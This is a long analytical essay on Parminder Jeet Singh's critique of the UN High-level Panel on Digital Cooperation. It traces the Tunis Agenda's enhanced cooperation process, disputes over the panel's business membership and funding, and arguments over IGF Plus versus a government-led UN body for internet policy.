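# Parminder Jeet Singh's critique of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

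## The panel, its report and where Singh stood

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the twenty-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 to propose how the world should cooperate on digital technology. Its co-chairs were the American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, then executive chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba. The panel completed its work in June 2019, when it gave Guterres its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*.

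Parminder Jeet Singh, of the Indian non-governmental organisation IT for Change, criticised the panel's proposals and what the UN built on them. He objected that they gave large companies a role in making public policy, which he believed should be left to governments, and that they bypassed what governments had agreed at a UN summit in 2005. By 2018 Singh had spent a decade pressing the UN to carry out that agreement.

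The terms "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" recur in the dispute. In a multilateral process, governments decide, usually through a UN body in which each state has a voice. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts work together, often as equals.

### What governments agreed in Tunis

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Its hardest question was who should make policy for the internet. The Internet Democracy Project's *Unlocking enhanced cooperation* recounts that some wanted a central intergovernmental body, while others, particularly civil society groups, wanted policy-making open to all stakeholders. The United States, Australia, Japan and, to an extent, the EU urged caution about any change. A last-minute compromise started two processes but did not settle the disagreement.

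The compromise is in WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually known as the Tunis Agenda, which both sides can cite. Paragraph 35 gives policy authority only to states: "Policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States." The private sector has an important role in developing the internet, in "the technical and economic fields", and civil society has one too, "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help to coordinate policy, and international organisations have a part in technical standards and "relevant policies". Yet two paragraphs later the same governments called for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", and their working definition of internet governance has governments, business and civil society developing shared rules "in their respective roles".

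One of the two processes became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting that began in 2006. Its mandate has twelve items, most of them about discussing, advising and exchanging information. The forum may also, "where appropriate, make recommendations", but governments gave it no oversight function and described it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

The other process was "enhanced cooperation". Under paragraph 69, it was meant to enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their responsibilities in international public policy for the internet. This meant equality among governments, not between governments and companies. The process excluded day-to-day technical matters that did not affect public policy. The Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006, with all stakeholders taking part in their respective roles.

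The governments did not name an institution. They accepted that current mechanisms did not deal adequately with many policy issues, and wrote that a multilateral process "could envisage" a new framework or mechanism "where justified". They also wrote that existing arrangements had "worked effectively". UN delegates then argued, on and off until 2018, over whether a new body was justified.

### Why enhanced cooperation stalled

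IT for Change's *Information about the suitability of Parminder Jeet Singh* is an undated note supporting his nomination to a UN working group. It naturally gives him and his organisation much of the credit for what followed, but its chronology is useful. After Tunis, enhanced cooperation had nearly vanished from UN discussion. In 2008 Singh lobbied inside the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the meetings, for a workshop on the subject at that year's forum in Hyderabad. The group at first refused, but some developing countries then backed the idea, and the subject was discussed in a plenary session with Singh among the panellists.

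In 2010 IT for Change proposed to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN commission that follows up WSIS, that the IGF and enhanced cooperation be treated as "distinct but complementary" processes. A General Assembly resolution included the phrase. The distinction mattered because several participants were arguing that the IGF already did the job and that a second process was unnecessary. India proposed a UN Committee on Internet-Related Policies in October 2011, and in December 2012 the General Assembly agreed to a working group on enhanced cooperation.

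That group worked through 2013 and 2014 and produced no agreed recommendations. The General Assembly, noting the "divergent views held by Member States", asked for another. CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) records that twenty-two states and twenty members from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities and international organisations met five times between September 2016 and January 2018, under the Brazilian ambassador Benedicto Fonseca Filho. They had 37 written contributions to work from. IT for Change's *enhanced cooperation* page lists the organisation among the five civil society members, and Singh was its participant. The second group also sent no recommendations. Its members disagreed over whether the UN needed a new institution and, in the end, over the nature, objectives and scope of the process they were supposed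 to implement.

Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and a colleague of Singh's in the Just Net Coalition, a civil society network, offered an explanation a few days after the last meeting. In *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues*, Hill (2018) described a split between people who thought the current mechanisms worked and needed only small improvements and people who thought they had failed. The first group would not accept a report that mentioned new mechanisms, and the second would not accept one that left them out, because the omission would have implied that none were needed. Both groups' best alternative to a deal was therefore to have no report.

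Hill blames the defenders for trying to keep criticism out of the text. The chair's report assigns no blame and refers to the "complexity and political sensitivity" of the topic. Hill's negotiating logic holds whichever side was at fault, but the outcome favoured the defenders, because without a report the existing arrangements stayed in place.

### Singh's position before the panel

Singh set out his view at a UN consultation in Geneva on 18 May 2012, and *CSTD meeting on enhanced cooperation* is his own text of the statement. He said that power over the internet lay first with the US government and the large American internet companies, then with a few rich countries acting through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe. Rules and designs from those places, he said, spread to everyone else. He argued that every country should therefore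 have an equal part in making policy, and he could see that happening only in the UN or something like it.

He then turned to the role of everyone who is not a government, which he called the elephant in the room. Singh thought that letting a representative of Google or Microsoft vote on policy at the same level as a government's representative would break with democratic principle, because big business expressly represents private interests. Civil society groups represent various shades of the public interest, but he did not want them to claim an equal part in the final decision either. He told the meeting that it need not stick too closely to the 2005 Tunis definition of roles, so long as it kept the distinction between public and private interest.

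Singh conceded that governments often represent their people badly, and that the gaps widen in global forums, but he took this as a reason to mend democracy rather than abandon it. A defender of the multistakeholder approach would object that an equal vote for a government that does not represent its citizens gives those citizens no say. Singh's reply was that democratising the global level will always help democracy within countries, but he offered this as a "firm belief" and gave no argument for it.

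Singh (2016) made the case more fully four years later in *Contribution to the guiding questions agreed during first meeting of the WGEC*, again writing in his own name. He put it to the second working group as a series of questions. He first asked whether there were important international policy issues concerning the internet, and thought there plainly were. He then asked whether all governments could deal with them on an equal footing, and answered that they could not, because there was no global forum for the purpose. He argued that others were filling the gap: the OECD's committee on digital policy, American law as applied abroad through American companies, and bodies the companies set up themselves, such as the Partnership on AI. He also asked where a developing country could turn if it had trouble with the way a global corporation handled data on its territory.

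Singh ended by asking what mechanism would work, and proposed a new UN agency. He modelled it partly on the OECD committee, in which governments decide after extensive discussion with everyone else. The choice was shrewd because rich countries would have to explain why a method they used among themselves was wrong for the world. He also made a concession by dropping the clause that had drawn much of the opposition to India's 2011 proposal. That clause would have let the proposed committee oversee the internet's technical bodies, including ICANN, the American non-profit that manages domain names. Singh's agency would still develop principles on how others manage the internet's critical resources, and would help negotiate a framework convention on the internet, somewhat like the one on climate change.

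Singh argued that the IGF exists so that people outside government can take part in debate, and that an equal footing is right for open debate. Making policy, in his view, is a different function that needs a different structure, in which a global corporation "certainly cannot have an equal role". He wrote this a year and a half before the panel existed, so he was not commenting on IGF Plus, the panel's later proposal to add policy-related units to the forum. But his objection to such a plan would follow from this view.

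Singh held that paragraph 69 of the 2005 text "clearly defined" enhanced cooperation. The paragraph supports him on the purpose of enhanced cooperation, since it is about governments and their equality with one another, but not on its form. It mentions no agency, and the group he was addressing broke up over the question of form.

### The panel's task and its report

Guterres announced the panel less than six months after the second working group's last meeting. He called the current means of international cooperation "unequal to the challenge" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018). Singh had been offering the same diagnosis for years. However, the UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Terms of Reference of the Panel* does not mention WSIS or enhanced cooperation. It gave the members nine months, a small secretariat and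 money from donors. They were to identify gaps and good practices, raise awareness of digital technology's effects on society and the economy, and recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable" systems of cooperation among all relevant actors. They were also to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect UN structures along with national, technical community and "industry prerogatives".

Jovan Kurbalija, one of the secretariat's two directors, described a further limit on the panel at the IGF in Paris in November 2018. According to the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *How Do We Strengthen Digital Cooperation?* (2018), Guterres had asked the panel to avoid creating new bodies or mechanisms and to make existing ones more efficient. That instruction ruled out, at least as a starting point, the kind of new body or mechanism Singh had been asking for since 2010.

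The consultation was large for the time available. The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *The Panel's Engagement* describes a listening phase in autumn 2018 and a second phase in spring 2019, when the panel tested draft recommendations with the people it had consulted. It counts 125 activities, 167 written submissions and more than 4,000 individuals, from 104 states, 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations, among others. Of roughly 1,200 core participants, 20% came from North America and 19% from Europe, compared with 13% from sub-Saharan Africa and 7% from South and Central Asia. The panel acknowledged a skew towards "male and Western voices", but said it had done better than many such exercises in the technology sector. At the Paris session, a delegate of the African Union Commission had already warned that the short timetable would make it difficult to produce an inclusive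 document.

The panel submitted its report on 10 June 2019. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* reproduces its five sets of recommendations, which in brief are:

1. Inclusion: affordable digital networks and digital financial and health services for every adult by 2030, with shared digital public goods and agreed ways to measure inclusion.
2. Capacity: regional and global help desks for governments, civil society and companies that need advice on digital issues.
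3. Human rights: a UN-wide review of how existing rights standards apply to new technologies, and human accountability for autonomous systems.
4. Trust and security: a global commitment that would set out a shared vision and strengthen norms for responsible uses of technology.
5. Global cooperation: an open consultation, led by the Secretary-General, on new mechanisms, with three models as the starting point and IGF Plus among them.

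Singh's critique bears mainly on the fifth. The executive summary, which appears in the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), calls for stronger multilateralism, complemented by more multistakeholder cooperation. Singh's main point was that multilateral processes must settle the issues that multistakeholder processes discuss, which the panel did not say in the summary. The panel's members endorsed the report as a whole, though they were not unanimous on every recommendation.

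### The texts behind the critique

Singh alone wrote the 2012 statement, the 2016 contribution and the answers to the first working group's questionnaire (Singh, 2013). The 2016 contribution has two jointly written annexes: a statement on ICANN by eight Indian organisations, including IT for Change, and a submission by the Just Net Coalition to a 2014 conference in São Paulo.

Activists founded the Just Net Coalition in Delhi the same year to defend "a just and equitable Internet", according to CETRI's *The Digital Justice Manifesto*. IT for Change is a member, but the coalition's statements are collective, and Singh did not necessarily draft them. In *The hypocrisy of the proposed Internet and data governance*, from about January 2019, the coalition complained that enhanced cooperation was "languishing" because of stonewalling by governments that were now preparing binding e-commerce rules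 among themselves. It did not mention the panel. On 25 November 2019 the coalition released its own *The Digital Justice Manifesto* (2019) at the IGF's venue in Berlin, the day before the forum's main session on the panel's report, with Singh on the programme to answer questions.

No statement by Singh about the panel from 2018 or 2019 has come to light. The transcript of the Paris session has no intervention under his name, and neither IT for Change nor the coalition is on the IGF's list of written responses to the report. The fullest statements of his critique, some of them joint letters, date from 2021 and respond to what the UN did with the panel's proposals.

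## Who sat on the panel, and the objection to industry influence

Six of the panel's twenty members came from business, more than from any other group. The High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Annexes* (2019) give each member's country and post but do not sort the members by sector. Going by their posts, they divide roughly like this:

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Jack Ma (Alibaba), Vinton Cerf (Google), Kira Radinsky (eBay), Sophie Soowon Eom (founder of two companies), Marina Kolesnik (executive and entrepreneur), Fadi Chehadé (Chehadé & Company) | 6 |
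| Government | Ministers Mohammed Al Gergawi (UAE), Nikolai Astrup (Norway) and Bogolo Kenewendo (Botswana); Doris Leuthard, former president of Switzerland | 4 |
| Universities and research | Yuichiro Anzai, Cathy Mulligan, Edson Prestes, Jean Tirole | 4 |
| Civil society | Isabel Guerrero Pulgar (IMAGO Global Grassroots), Nanjira Sambuli (World Wide Web Foundation), Dhananjayan Sriskandarajah (Oxfam GB) | 3 |
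| Philanthropy | Melinda Gates (Gates Foundation) | 1 |
| Hard to class | Marina Kaljurand (Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace), Akaliza Keza Ntwari ("ICT advocate and entrepreneur") | 2 |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Chehadé had once run ICANN, but Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018) listed him at appointment as a partner at ABRY Partners, a private equity firm, so he probably belongs with business. Ntwari would be a seventh business member if "entrepreneur" counts for more than "advocate", and Gates would be an eighth if a foundation built on the Microsoft fortune belongs with the technology industry. On the narrowest count, only Ma, Cerf and Radinsky held posts at large technology companies. Business therefore had between three and eight seats, which was not a majority on any count, though the widest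 count included both chairs.

In 2018, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, joined Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International in objecting to the balance of the panel's membership. In APC's *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel*, the four organisations called the panel "weighted towards business" and worried that several members came from multinationals with vested interests in the outcome. Business had twice as many members as civil society, which partly supports their objection. They also saw a skew towards the global North. Seven members came from Africa, Latin America, China or the Gulf, and none from South Asia, although Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian co-director of the secretariat, took part ex officio.

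### Who paid

The annexes list thirteen donors. Eight were governments (China, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the UAE), four were foundations (Ford, Robert Bosch, Global Challenges and the UN Foundation), and the last was the IGF secretariat. No company is on the list, and neither is the Gates Foundation. The annexes give no amounts and include help in kind as well as money, so they do not show who gave most. Five of the eight donor governments had a national on the panel, and two of those nationals were serving ministers. If donors gained influence by donating, governments had more chance of it than companies.

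The panel thanked Alibaba, JD.com, Infosys, Nokia, Tata Consultancy Services and Verizon for supporting its consultation, along with the World Economic Forum and the International Chamber of Commerce. It also thanked APC and Access Now, which had criticised its membership. The annexes list support staff only for the co-chairs, four people for Ma and two for Gates.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

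No text by Singh about the panel's membership has come to light. The principle behind the objection is in his statements of 2012 and 2016, where he argued that private interests should not have an equal part in making public policy. It is also in the Just Net Coalition's open letter to Guterres of 8 March 2021, reproduced in ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*. That was a joint letter, with IT for Change among its sixteen initial signatories. They asked for a democratic system of digital governance, "keeping vested corporate interests at bay". Their target was the High Level Multistakeholder Body, which the Secretary-General had proposed in 2020 and which they expected to have company seats and private funding. Applied to the panel, the reasoning would go:

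1. Companies have a stake in the rules for digital technology.
2. Those who have a stake in the rules should not frame them.
3. The panel let company people help to frame them.
4. Its advice is therefore suspect.

Companies clearly have a stake in the panel's work, but that alone does not set them apart, because governments have stakes too. The panel's terms of reference list trade and cross-border data flows as themes, and Alibaba, eBay and Google all do business across borders. As for governments, APC and its partners warned the panel about states that call for greater security while weakening encryption and carrying out mass surveillance.

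Singh objected to private interests having an equal part in the final decision, but the UN agency he proposed in 2016 would still have consulted companies. The broader claim that nobody with a stake should frame the rules goes too far, because it would also exclude internet users and IT for Change. The signatories of 2021 similarly found equal seats for companies "acceptable" on the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, because it basically plans the programme of a yearly meeting. By the critics' own test, then, what the panel did matters more than who sat on it.

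The panel's defenders can answer that it only advised. Its terms of reference describe the report as an independent contribution to public debate that would support governments in their consultations, and governments were free to ignore it. But the panel still had some power over the result because it chose the options. Its three models were the starting point for the consultation that followed, and Guterres based his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on its report.

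The argument therefore applies to the panel only if choosing the options for a public decision is itself a public function. In the 2021 letter, the signatories came close to saying this. They treated "choosing, shaping and incubating policy approaches" as a policy role, and feared that the new body's recommendations would pass for global norms because no other UN body was making any. But they were writing about a standing body, and the point has less force against a panel that produced one report and disbanded.

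It is hard to establish how far people from companies shaped the panel's report. They were a minority on any count, but the members endorsed a common text rather than deciding everything by vote, and chairs can influence a text more than their numbers suggest. The annexes do not record who argued for what. Singh objected most to the omission of a new UN body in which governments would make policy, but company influence may not explain that omission. Under its terms of reference, the panel had to respect current UN structures, and Jovan Kurbalija, co-director of its secretariat, said at the Paris forum in 2018 that Guterres had asked the panel to avoid creating new bodies.

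Under the terms of reference, members also served "in their personal capacity", so Google could not instruct Cerf as a government instructs its delegate. APC and its partners saw the same advantage in having members who did not represent states, since government positions had helped to deadlock earlier UN groups. But a member serving in a personal capacity could still have a company salary or shares, and Ma was still Alibaba's executive chairman when the report came out. The usual remedy is to disclose such interests. The terms of reference asked for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise but did not require members to declare what they owned or who paid them.

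The panel's wide consultation is a better answer to the charge that it shut people out. In its *Response to the report of the UN Secretary General's High Level Panel* (2019), APC congratulated the panel and said it appreciated the panel's openness to input. The panel consulted more companies than civil society organisations, though it also heard from 188 think tanks and academic institutions. The consultation doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the people consulted did not choose what went into the final text.

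The argument gives good reason to read the panel's advice closely, especially where it affects the members' own businesses, but it does not show that the advice was wrong or that companies wrote it.

### A problem of trust or of power

Anita Gurumurthy, Singh's colleague at IT for Change, thought the panel had misread the problem. In a statement to the forum on 8 December 2021, she said the panel blamed the failures of multistakeholder cooperation on a lack of trust and humility, while she blamed inequality (Gurumurthy, 2021, *Anita Gurumurthy's Statement at IGF session*). When participants have very unequal resources, the strongest come to dominate the network, and without clear responsibility, nobody can be held to account. More trust would not change either condition. She added that transnational digital companies' main interest in cooperation is to keep things as they are.

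The panel's draft declaration, as quoted by the Internet Governance Project, a US-based academic research group, listed "exploitative behaviour by companies" among the world's digital problems, along with regulation that stifles innovation and trade. This does not answer Gurumurthy's objection to concentrated power, because a company can treat its users decently and still dominate rule-making. The only figure she cited comes from a study, which found that it took 95 countries to match the number of civil society organisations from the United States at the IGF. That is evidence of unequal representation within civil society, but not much evidence about companies.

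The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development and favours multistakeholder governance, also had doubts about the panel's emphasis on trust. It attributed the decline of trust to wider social and geopolitical changes, and argued that governments made it worse by banning encryption or forcing companies to keep data within national borders. Gurumurthy also saw the decline as partly a symptom, but wanted states to take more responsibility, while the Internet Society feared what some states were already doing.

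Gurumurthy named Ma and Gates as the panel's chairs but did not argue that their presence caused the misreading. An article on the website Bot Populi, which is not attributed to Singh, calls the two chairs icons of digital capitalism and "philanthro-capitalism", and treats the panel's influence on Guterres as a sign of Big Tech's hold over policy. It does not explain how the chairs affected the text.

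### Two standards for governments

In its collective statement of about January 2019, the Just Net Coalition accused some states of inconsistency over who should take part in negotiations. It said they demanded multistakeholder talks, which include companies, on internet governance but sought purely intergovernmental talks on e-commerce, even though the e-commerce talks would cover spam, cybersecurity, the connections between networks and the handling of data.

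Its best example was how some countries responded to disagreement about spam. In an expert group of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, they refused to discuss how to reconcile the 1988 and 2012 versions of a telecommunications treaty because governments disagreed about spam and other key issues. At the World Trade Organization, some of the same countries took disagreement as a reason for like-minded states to negotiate binding rules on spam among themselves.

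Those states could reply that a trade agreement binds governments, so governments have to negotiate it. But that reply would concede much of Singh's argument about binding rules. They would then have to explain why governments may settle data policy among themselves in a trade negotiation but not at the UN.

The coalition also had to explain why it wanted governments to decide internet policy but objected when they tried to do so in e-commerce talks. It answered that the talks left out many states and so failed the test of "equal footing" set in 2005. It also complained that the talks were closed to civil society while business was encouraged to lobby. This position is consistent, but it shifts the criticism from the panel to particular states. It also makes the panel's membership seem slightly less important, because binding rules on data could come from trade talks in which the panel had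 no part.

### Other objections, and a welcome

Not all critics of business influence shared Singh's remedy. APC and its partners blamed "rigid interpretations of UN texts such as the Tunis Agenda" for years of deadlock, and were wary of anything that would consolidate government control. They wanted more civil society members on the panel, and more accountability from both companies and governments. They saw some justification for leaving out veterans of the internet governance debates, but feared this would make the recommendations less legitimate. A columnist on APC's site in 2019 liked the newcomers for the same reason, but was uneasy about chairs from "the corporate and philanthropic sides of Big IT".

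The Internet Society (2019) criticised the lack of transparency about how members were chosen, as well as the panel's unclear mandate. The complaint about transparency is easier to substantiate than the charge of corporate influence, because the terms of reference describe what the membership should look like but give no procedure for choosing it.

On the day the report appeared, John Denton, secretary-general of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), said in the ICC's *UN High-Level on Panel Digital Cooperation recognises importance of multistakeholder dialogue* (2019) that business was "delighted" to see the report's spirit of inclusive collaboration. The ICC's approval is weak evidence that companies got what they wanted, because APC also congratulated the panel, even though it had complained about the number of business members.

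The Internet Governance Project doubted that the membership mattered much. It argued that UN panels of prominent people are no more effective than other groups and only look more effective because of the famous names. It objected to the top-down method, whichever sector the members came from, and predicted that the report would probably have no impact on internet governance. The report did lead to a new body at the IGF, the Leadership Panel, and Cerf became its first chair, so the dispute over company members had some practical importance.

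## IGF Plus and the two other proposed models

The panel could not agree on one design for global digital cooperation, so it offered three in the fourth chapter of its report. IGF Plus would enlarge the existing Internet Governance Forum. The distributed co-governance architecture would extend the methods of the internet's technical bodies to wider policy questions, and the digital commons architecture would borrow from international agreements on the sea and the climate. Singh and his allies concentrated on IGF Plus, which they saw as turning a discussion forum into a place where companies help make policy.

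### What IGF Plus would add

An advisory group based on the forum's current Multistakeholder Advisory Group would plan the yearly meeting, choose a few policy issues to focus on each year, and look out for issues that no existing body covered.

A cooperation accelerator would bring together organisations already working on the same issue. Its members would come from government, business and civil society. They would look for points on which the forum's existing coalitions agreed, and start new coalitions where they saw a need.

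When someone reported a gap in regulation, the policy incubator would check whether existing rules could fill it. If they could not, it would form a group of interested stakeholders to write a proposal for governments or other bodies with the power to decide. The incubator would make no legally binding decisions, but it would track what happened to its proposals.

An observatory and help desk would track digital policy, collect good practice, and refer requests for help, such as with drafting a law, to people who could provide it. Voluntary contributions would pay for all this, and the secretariat would have a direct link to the Secretary-General's office.

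### Co-governance and the digital commons

The distributed co-governance architecture follows the model of bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, in which volunteers develop technical standards without waiting for a treaty. People and organisations with an interest in a particular problem would form a "digital cooperation network" and design a norm. Support platforms would host these networks, and a loose "network of networks" would coordinate them. The norms would be voluntary unless an authority with the power to do so chose to enforce them. Singh's objection to giving companies an equal role would apply here at least as strongly as to IGF Plus, since companies would help write norms in networks that need not belong to the UN.

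Under the digital commons architecture, work would run on separate tracks, and an annual meeting would bring the results together. A UN agency or an industry consortium could lead a track. In 2016 Singh wanted states to negotiate a framework convention on the internet, somewhat like the one they had negotiated on climate change. The model's comparison with the sea and the climate may therefore seem close to his thinking, but it doesn't share his reliance on negotiation between states.

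A columnist on APC's site thought all three models were so complex that only those with "big resources" could easily navigate them. This practical objection would apply even if the models' mandates were perfect.

### One norm on data sharing

Suppose several African and Asian cities want traffic data from ride-hailing companies to plan bus routes, and the companies refuse. Under IGF Plus, the advisory group makes data sharing one of the year's main issues. The cooperation accelerator brings in transport ministries, city governments, the companies, privacy groups and standards bodies, who agree on little except that passengers should stay anonymous. So far they are only talking, but the advisory group has already used some power by choosing this issue over others.

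The policy incubator finds that no existing rule obliges the companies to share the data, and forms a drafting group. After some months the group proposes that any company with more than a million users in a country should give cities anonymised data on request, free of charge. The group had to choose that threshold and decide who pays, and a company in it could have argued for five million users on equal terms with the ministries. Legislators make choices of this kind, so the discussion has become policy-making in substance.

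The norm has no legal force yet, and governments can adopt, change or ignore it. A ministry with plenty of lawyers will probably rewrite it, but one without them may ask the help desk for advice on drafting a law, and the help desk may well refer it to people who know the incubator's text. If governments have no UN body where they can revise that text together, each has to deal with it alone, and the incubator's draft is the obvious place to start.

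### Does the forum have a mandate for this?

The mandate objection appears in Annex 1 of the Just Net Coalition's open letter to Guterres of March 2021, which is available in full in Brave New Europe's *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*. Although this joint letter mainly targeted the High Level Multistakeholder Body, the signatories also held that there was "no scope" for an IGF Plus. Their argument runs as follows:

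1. WSIS set up two processes, a multistakeholder forum for discussing policy and a multilateral process for making it.
2. The General Assembly called the two processes distinct.
3. A UN working group considered similar additions to the IGF and rejected them.
4. IGF Plus would give the discussion forum a part in making policy, and so would merge the two.
5. IGF Plus therefore has no mandate.

The Tunis text supports the separation for final decisions. At the World Summit on the Information Society, governments reserved policy authority to states and recognised, in paragraph 68, that governments should develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". But in paragraph 52 they urged international organisations to let all stakeholders take part in "policy decision-making", and in paragraph 73 they described the IGF as both multilateral and multi-stakeholder. They also allowed the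 IGF to make recommendations where appropriate, which let it propose policy without deciding it.

The General Assembly did treat enhanced cooperation and the IGF separately, in different paragraphs of the *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly* that followed the Tunis summit. Later resolutions described the two as distinct but complementary. The signatories rely on the word "distinct", but "complementary" suggests that the forum's work should feed into policy-making, which is roughly what the panel wanted the incubator to do.

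The claim about the working group is weaker. The CSTD working group on improvements to the IGF finished in 2012, and Singh was one of its civil society participants. In its final report, the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2012), the group kept the IGF "non-binding, non-decision-making" and asked it for messages that map where opinions converge and diverge. The group did not adopt a proposal, listed by the United Nations (2011), that the forum should try "to make recommendations", so the signatories are right to that extent.

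But the group did not necessarily reject what it left out. According to CSTD's *Chairman's summary of the meeting* (2012), members disagreed about whether to print rival proposals in footnotes, so the chair kept only the text everyone agreed on. They also ran out of time to discuss every proposal. An earlier draft, CSTD's *Chairman's preliminary consolidated version of the rolling document* (2012), lists "Recommendations conveyed to national governments" among its points of broad agreement. The final report encourages an Internet Governance Observatory, though in a passage about helping newcomers. The group also reaffirmed the IGF's whole mandate, including the clause on recommendations.

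India's government wanted the forum to use that clause much more. In *India’s Inputs to the Questionnaire circulated by the Chair*, which it submitted to the same group in 2011, it argued that the "emerging issues" on which the IGF may make recommendations include every policy issue that still lacks a satisfactory answer. It thought the forum's most significant shortcoming was its failure to produce any recommendations.

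Singh's own earlier proposals are harder to reconcile with the mandate argument. In *First Set of Contributions to the Working Group on IGF Improvements*, Singh (2011) suggested that members of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group and some outsiders form committees on particular issues. The committees would prepare background papers, work between the yearly meetings and draft recommendations or sets of options for policy-making bodies, which he expected to respond in full. This proposal closely resembles the policy incubator. He also wrote that the advisory group needed to be "much more than just a program committee". Ten years later, the signatories considered equal seats for companies in that group acceptable because its role was basically to plan the programme.

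In 2011 Singh wanted public money for the forum and recommended giving business seats to trade associations instead of individual companies, as the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee does. He also saw the IGF as a complement to enhanced cooperation, through which governments would make the policy. IGF Plus came with none of these conditions, which is an important difference. The signatories feared that a new body would fill the gap left by the lack of a governmental one, and this fear does not depend on what a working group did or did not reject in 2012.

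The IGF's mandate formally allows an incubator that makes recommendations, but not one that makes decisions. The better objection to IGF Plus is that people might come to treat its recommendations as decisions if there is no governmental body alongside it.

### The World Economic Forum's plan

The signatories also believed the idea came from the Global Redesign Initiative, a project the World Economic Forum ran around 2010. Drawing on a guide to the project from the University of Massachusetts Boston, they wrote that it aimed to turn multistakeholder consultation into multistakeholder governance, in which people outside government would make global policy decisions instead of only advising on them. The change would begin with problems that have an online side, and as more problems acquired one, multistakeholder institutions would become "the default in international cooperation". The signatories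 saw the same progression from the IGF to IGF Plus, and the same use of "cooperation" to mean policy-making.

The similarity is real, but it doesn't show that anyone was carrying out a plan. The IGF is older than the initiative, and many groups will propose ways to strengthen a forum with few tangible results. In 2011, India and Singh both wanted the IGF to make recommendations, and nobody would conclude that they were following the World Economic Forum. The panel did thank the World Economic Forum for supporting its consultation, but it also thanked APC and Access Now. To show intent, the signatories would need a document or a person connecting the initiative with the fourth chapter of the panel's report, and they cite neither.

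The signatories also cited the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX and the UN's Food Systems Summit as moves in the same direction. If those are fair examples, multistakeholder governance was spreading through health and food policy without first taking over internet governance. That looks more like a general trend at the UN than a plan that starts online. But the signatories did not need to prove intent, because any shift of decisions towards companies under IGF Plus would happen whoever first thought of the model.

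### The case for IGF Plus

The panel acknowledged in its report that only governments can make laws. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Consultation on the follow-up on the UN Secretary-General’s High-Level Panel* (2020), Guterres similarly suggested at the Berlin forum in November 2019 that people at the IGF could agree on basic principles and then take them to the bodies that set norms. This answers the charge that the forum would legislate, but not the worry that the data-sharing norm could shape what ministries do before any of them made it law.

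APC preferred IGF Plus to the other two models and held that multilateral and multistakeholder approaches are both necessary and can coexist. It had worked inside the IGF for years and thought the forum was best placed to continue work on policies and norms. It cited an IGF group on gender and access that had produced recommendations on online gender-based violence in 2015 and 2016 without stopping governments from making their own policy. But APC had doubts about the design. It said that voluntary funding had been "woefully insufficient", that the panel had not explained how the new units would attract more governments, and that the forum's existing groups already did much of the proposed work.

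APC also wanted the policy incubator to consolidate the IGF's "policy development role", so that states would have a reason to attend. Singh's allies could quote this against APC, because they also thought the incubator would develop policy, though they disagreed with APC about whether it should.

Most people at the January 2020 consultation in Geneva wanted to build on existing arrangements such as the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and discussed how to make it politically relevant without turning it into a norm-setting process. In a survey that June, reported in the IGF's *Consultations run across the National, Regional, Sub-Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives* (2020), 85% of respondents chose IGF Plus as the best of the three models and close to 90% found the policy incubator useful. Recommendations by the forum had 84% support, and many respondents commented that it should still take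 no decisions. Only 36% answered the question about distributed co-governance, and they generally found it complex and hard to understand.

The survey had 111 respondents, and national and regional versions of the IGF ran it through their own networks. It is good evidence that people who already valued the IGF wanted more of it, but it shows little about the views of governments or people who stayed away. Popularity is also no substitute for a mandate that only states can give. Some of the dissenters feared that recommendations would spoil the forum as a place for open dialogue, a different worry from Singh's.

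### Ray's criticism of the "systems" approach

The panel also recommended a multistakeholder "systems" approach to "cooperation and regulation", which goes further than discussion. Trisha Ray (2019), then writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, rejected it in *The UNSG High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation outlines the challenge* because she thought multistakeholder processes had failed to produce workable and equitable solutions. She also objected that the panel had not explained how to combine them with multilateral processes, or who decides what a "stable" digital world is.

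Ray argued that no crucial change can happen unless states accept it, and that the people who most need change, especially minorities whom states persecute, lack the bargaining power to get it. To have any effect in international forums, a group must be organised and have the money to keep attending. Singh similarly complained in 2011 that completely open forums fill up with those who can afford to attend. But Ray did not trust states to speak for those who most need change either, so her criticism counts against Singh's remedy as well as the panel's.

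### A mechanism led by governments

Singh wanted a UN body in which governments make policy after consulting everyone else. In 2016 he modelled it on the OECD's committee on digital policy, but India's government had proposed something similar in 2011. Its submission on the IGF that year called for a multilateral decision-making body that would draw on the forum's insights. That October, an Indian member of parliament presented a plan to the General Assembly. *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)* (Dushyant Singh, 2011) describes a committee of fifty member states with four advisory groups, for civil society, business, international organisations, and the technical and academic communities. IT for Change hosts the text, but it is a government statement, not Parminder Jeet Singh's.

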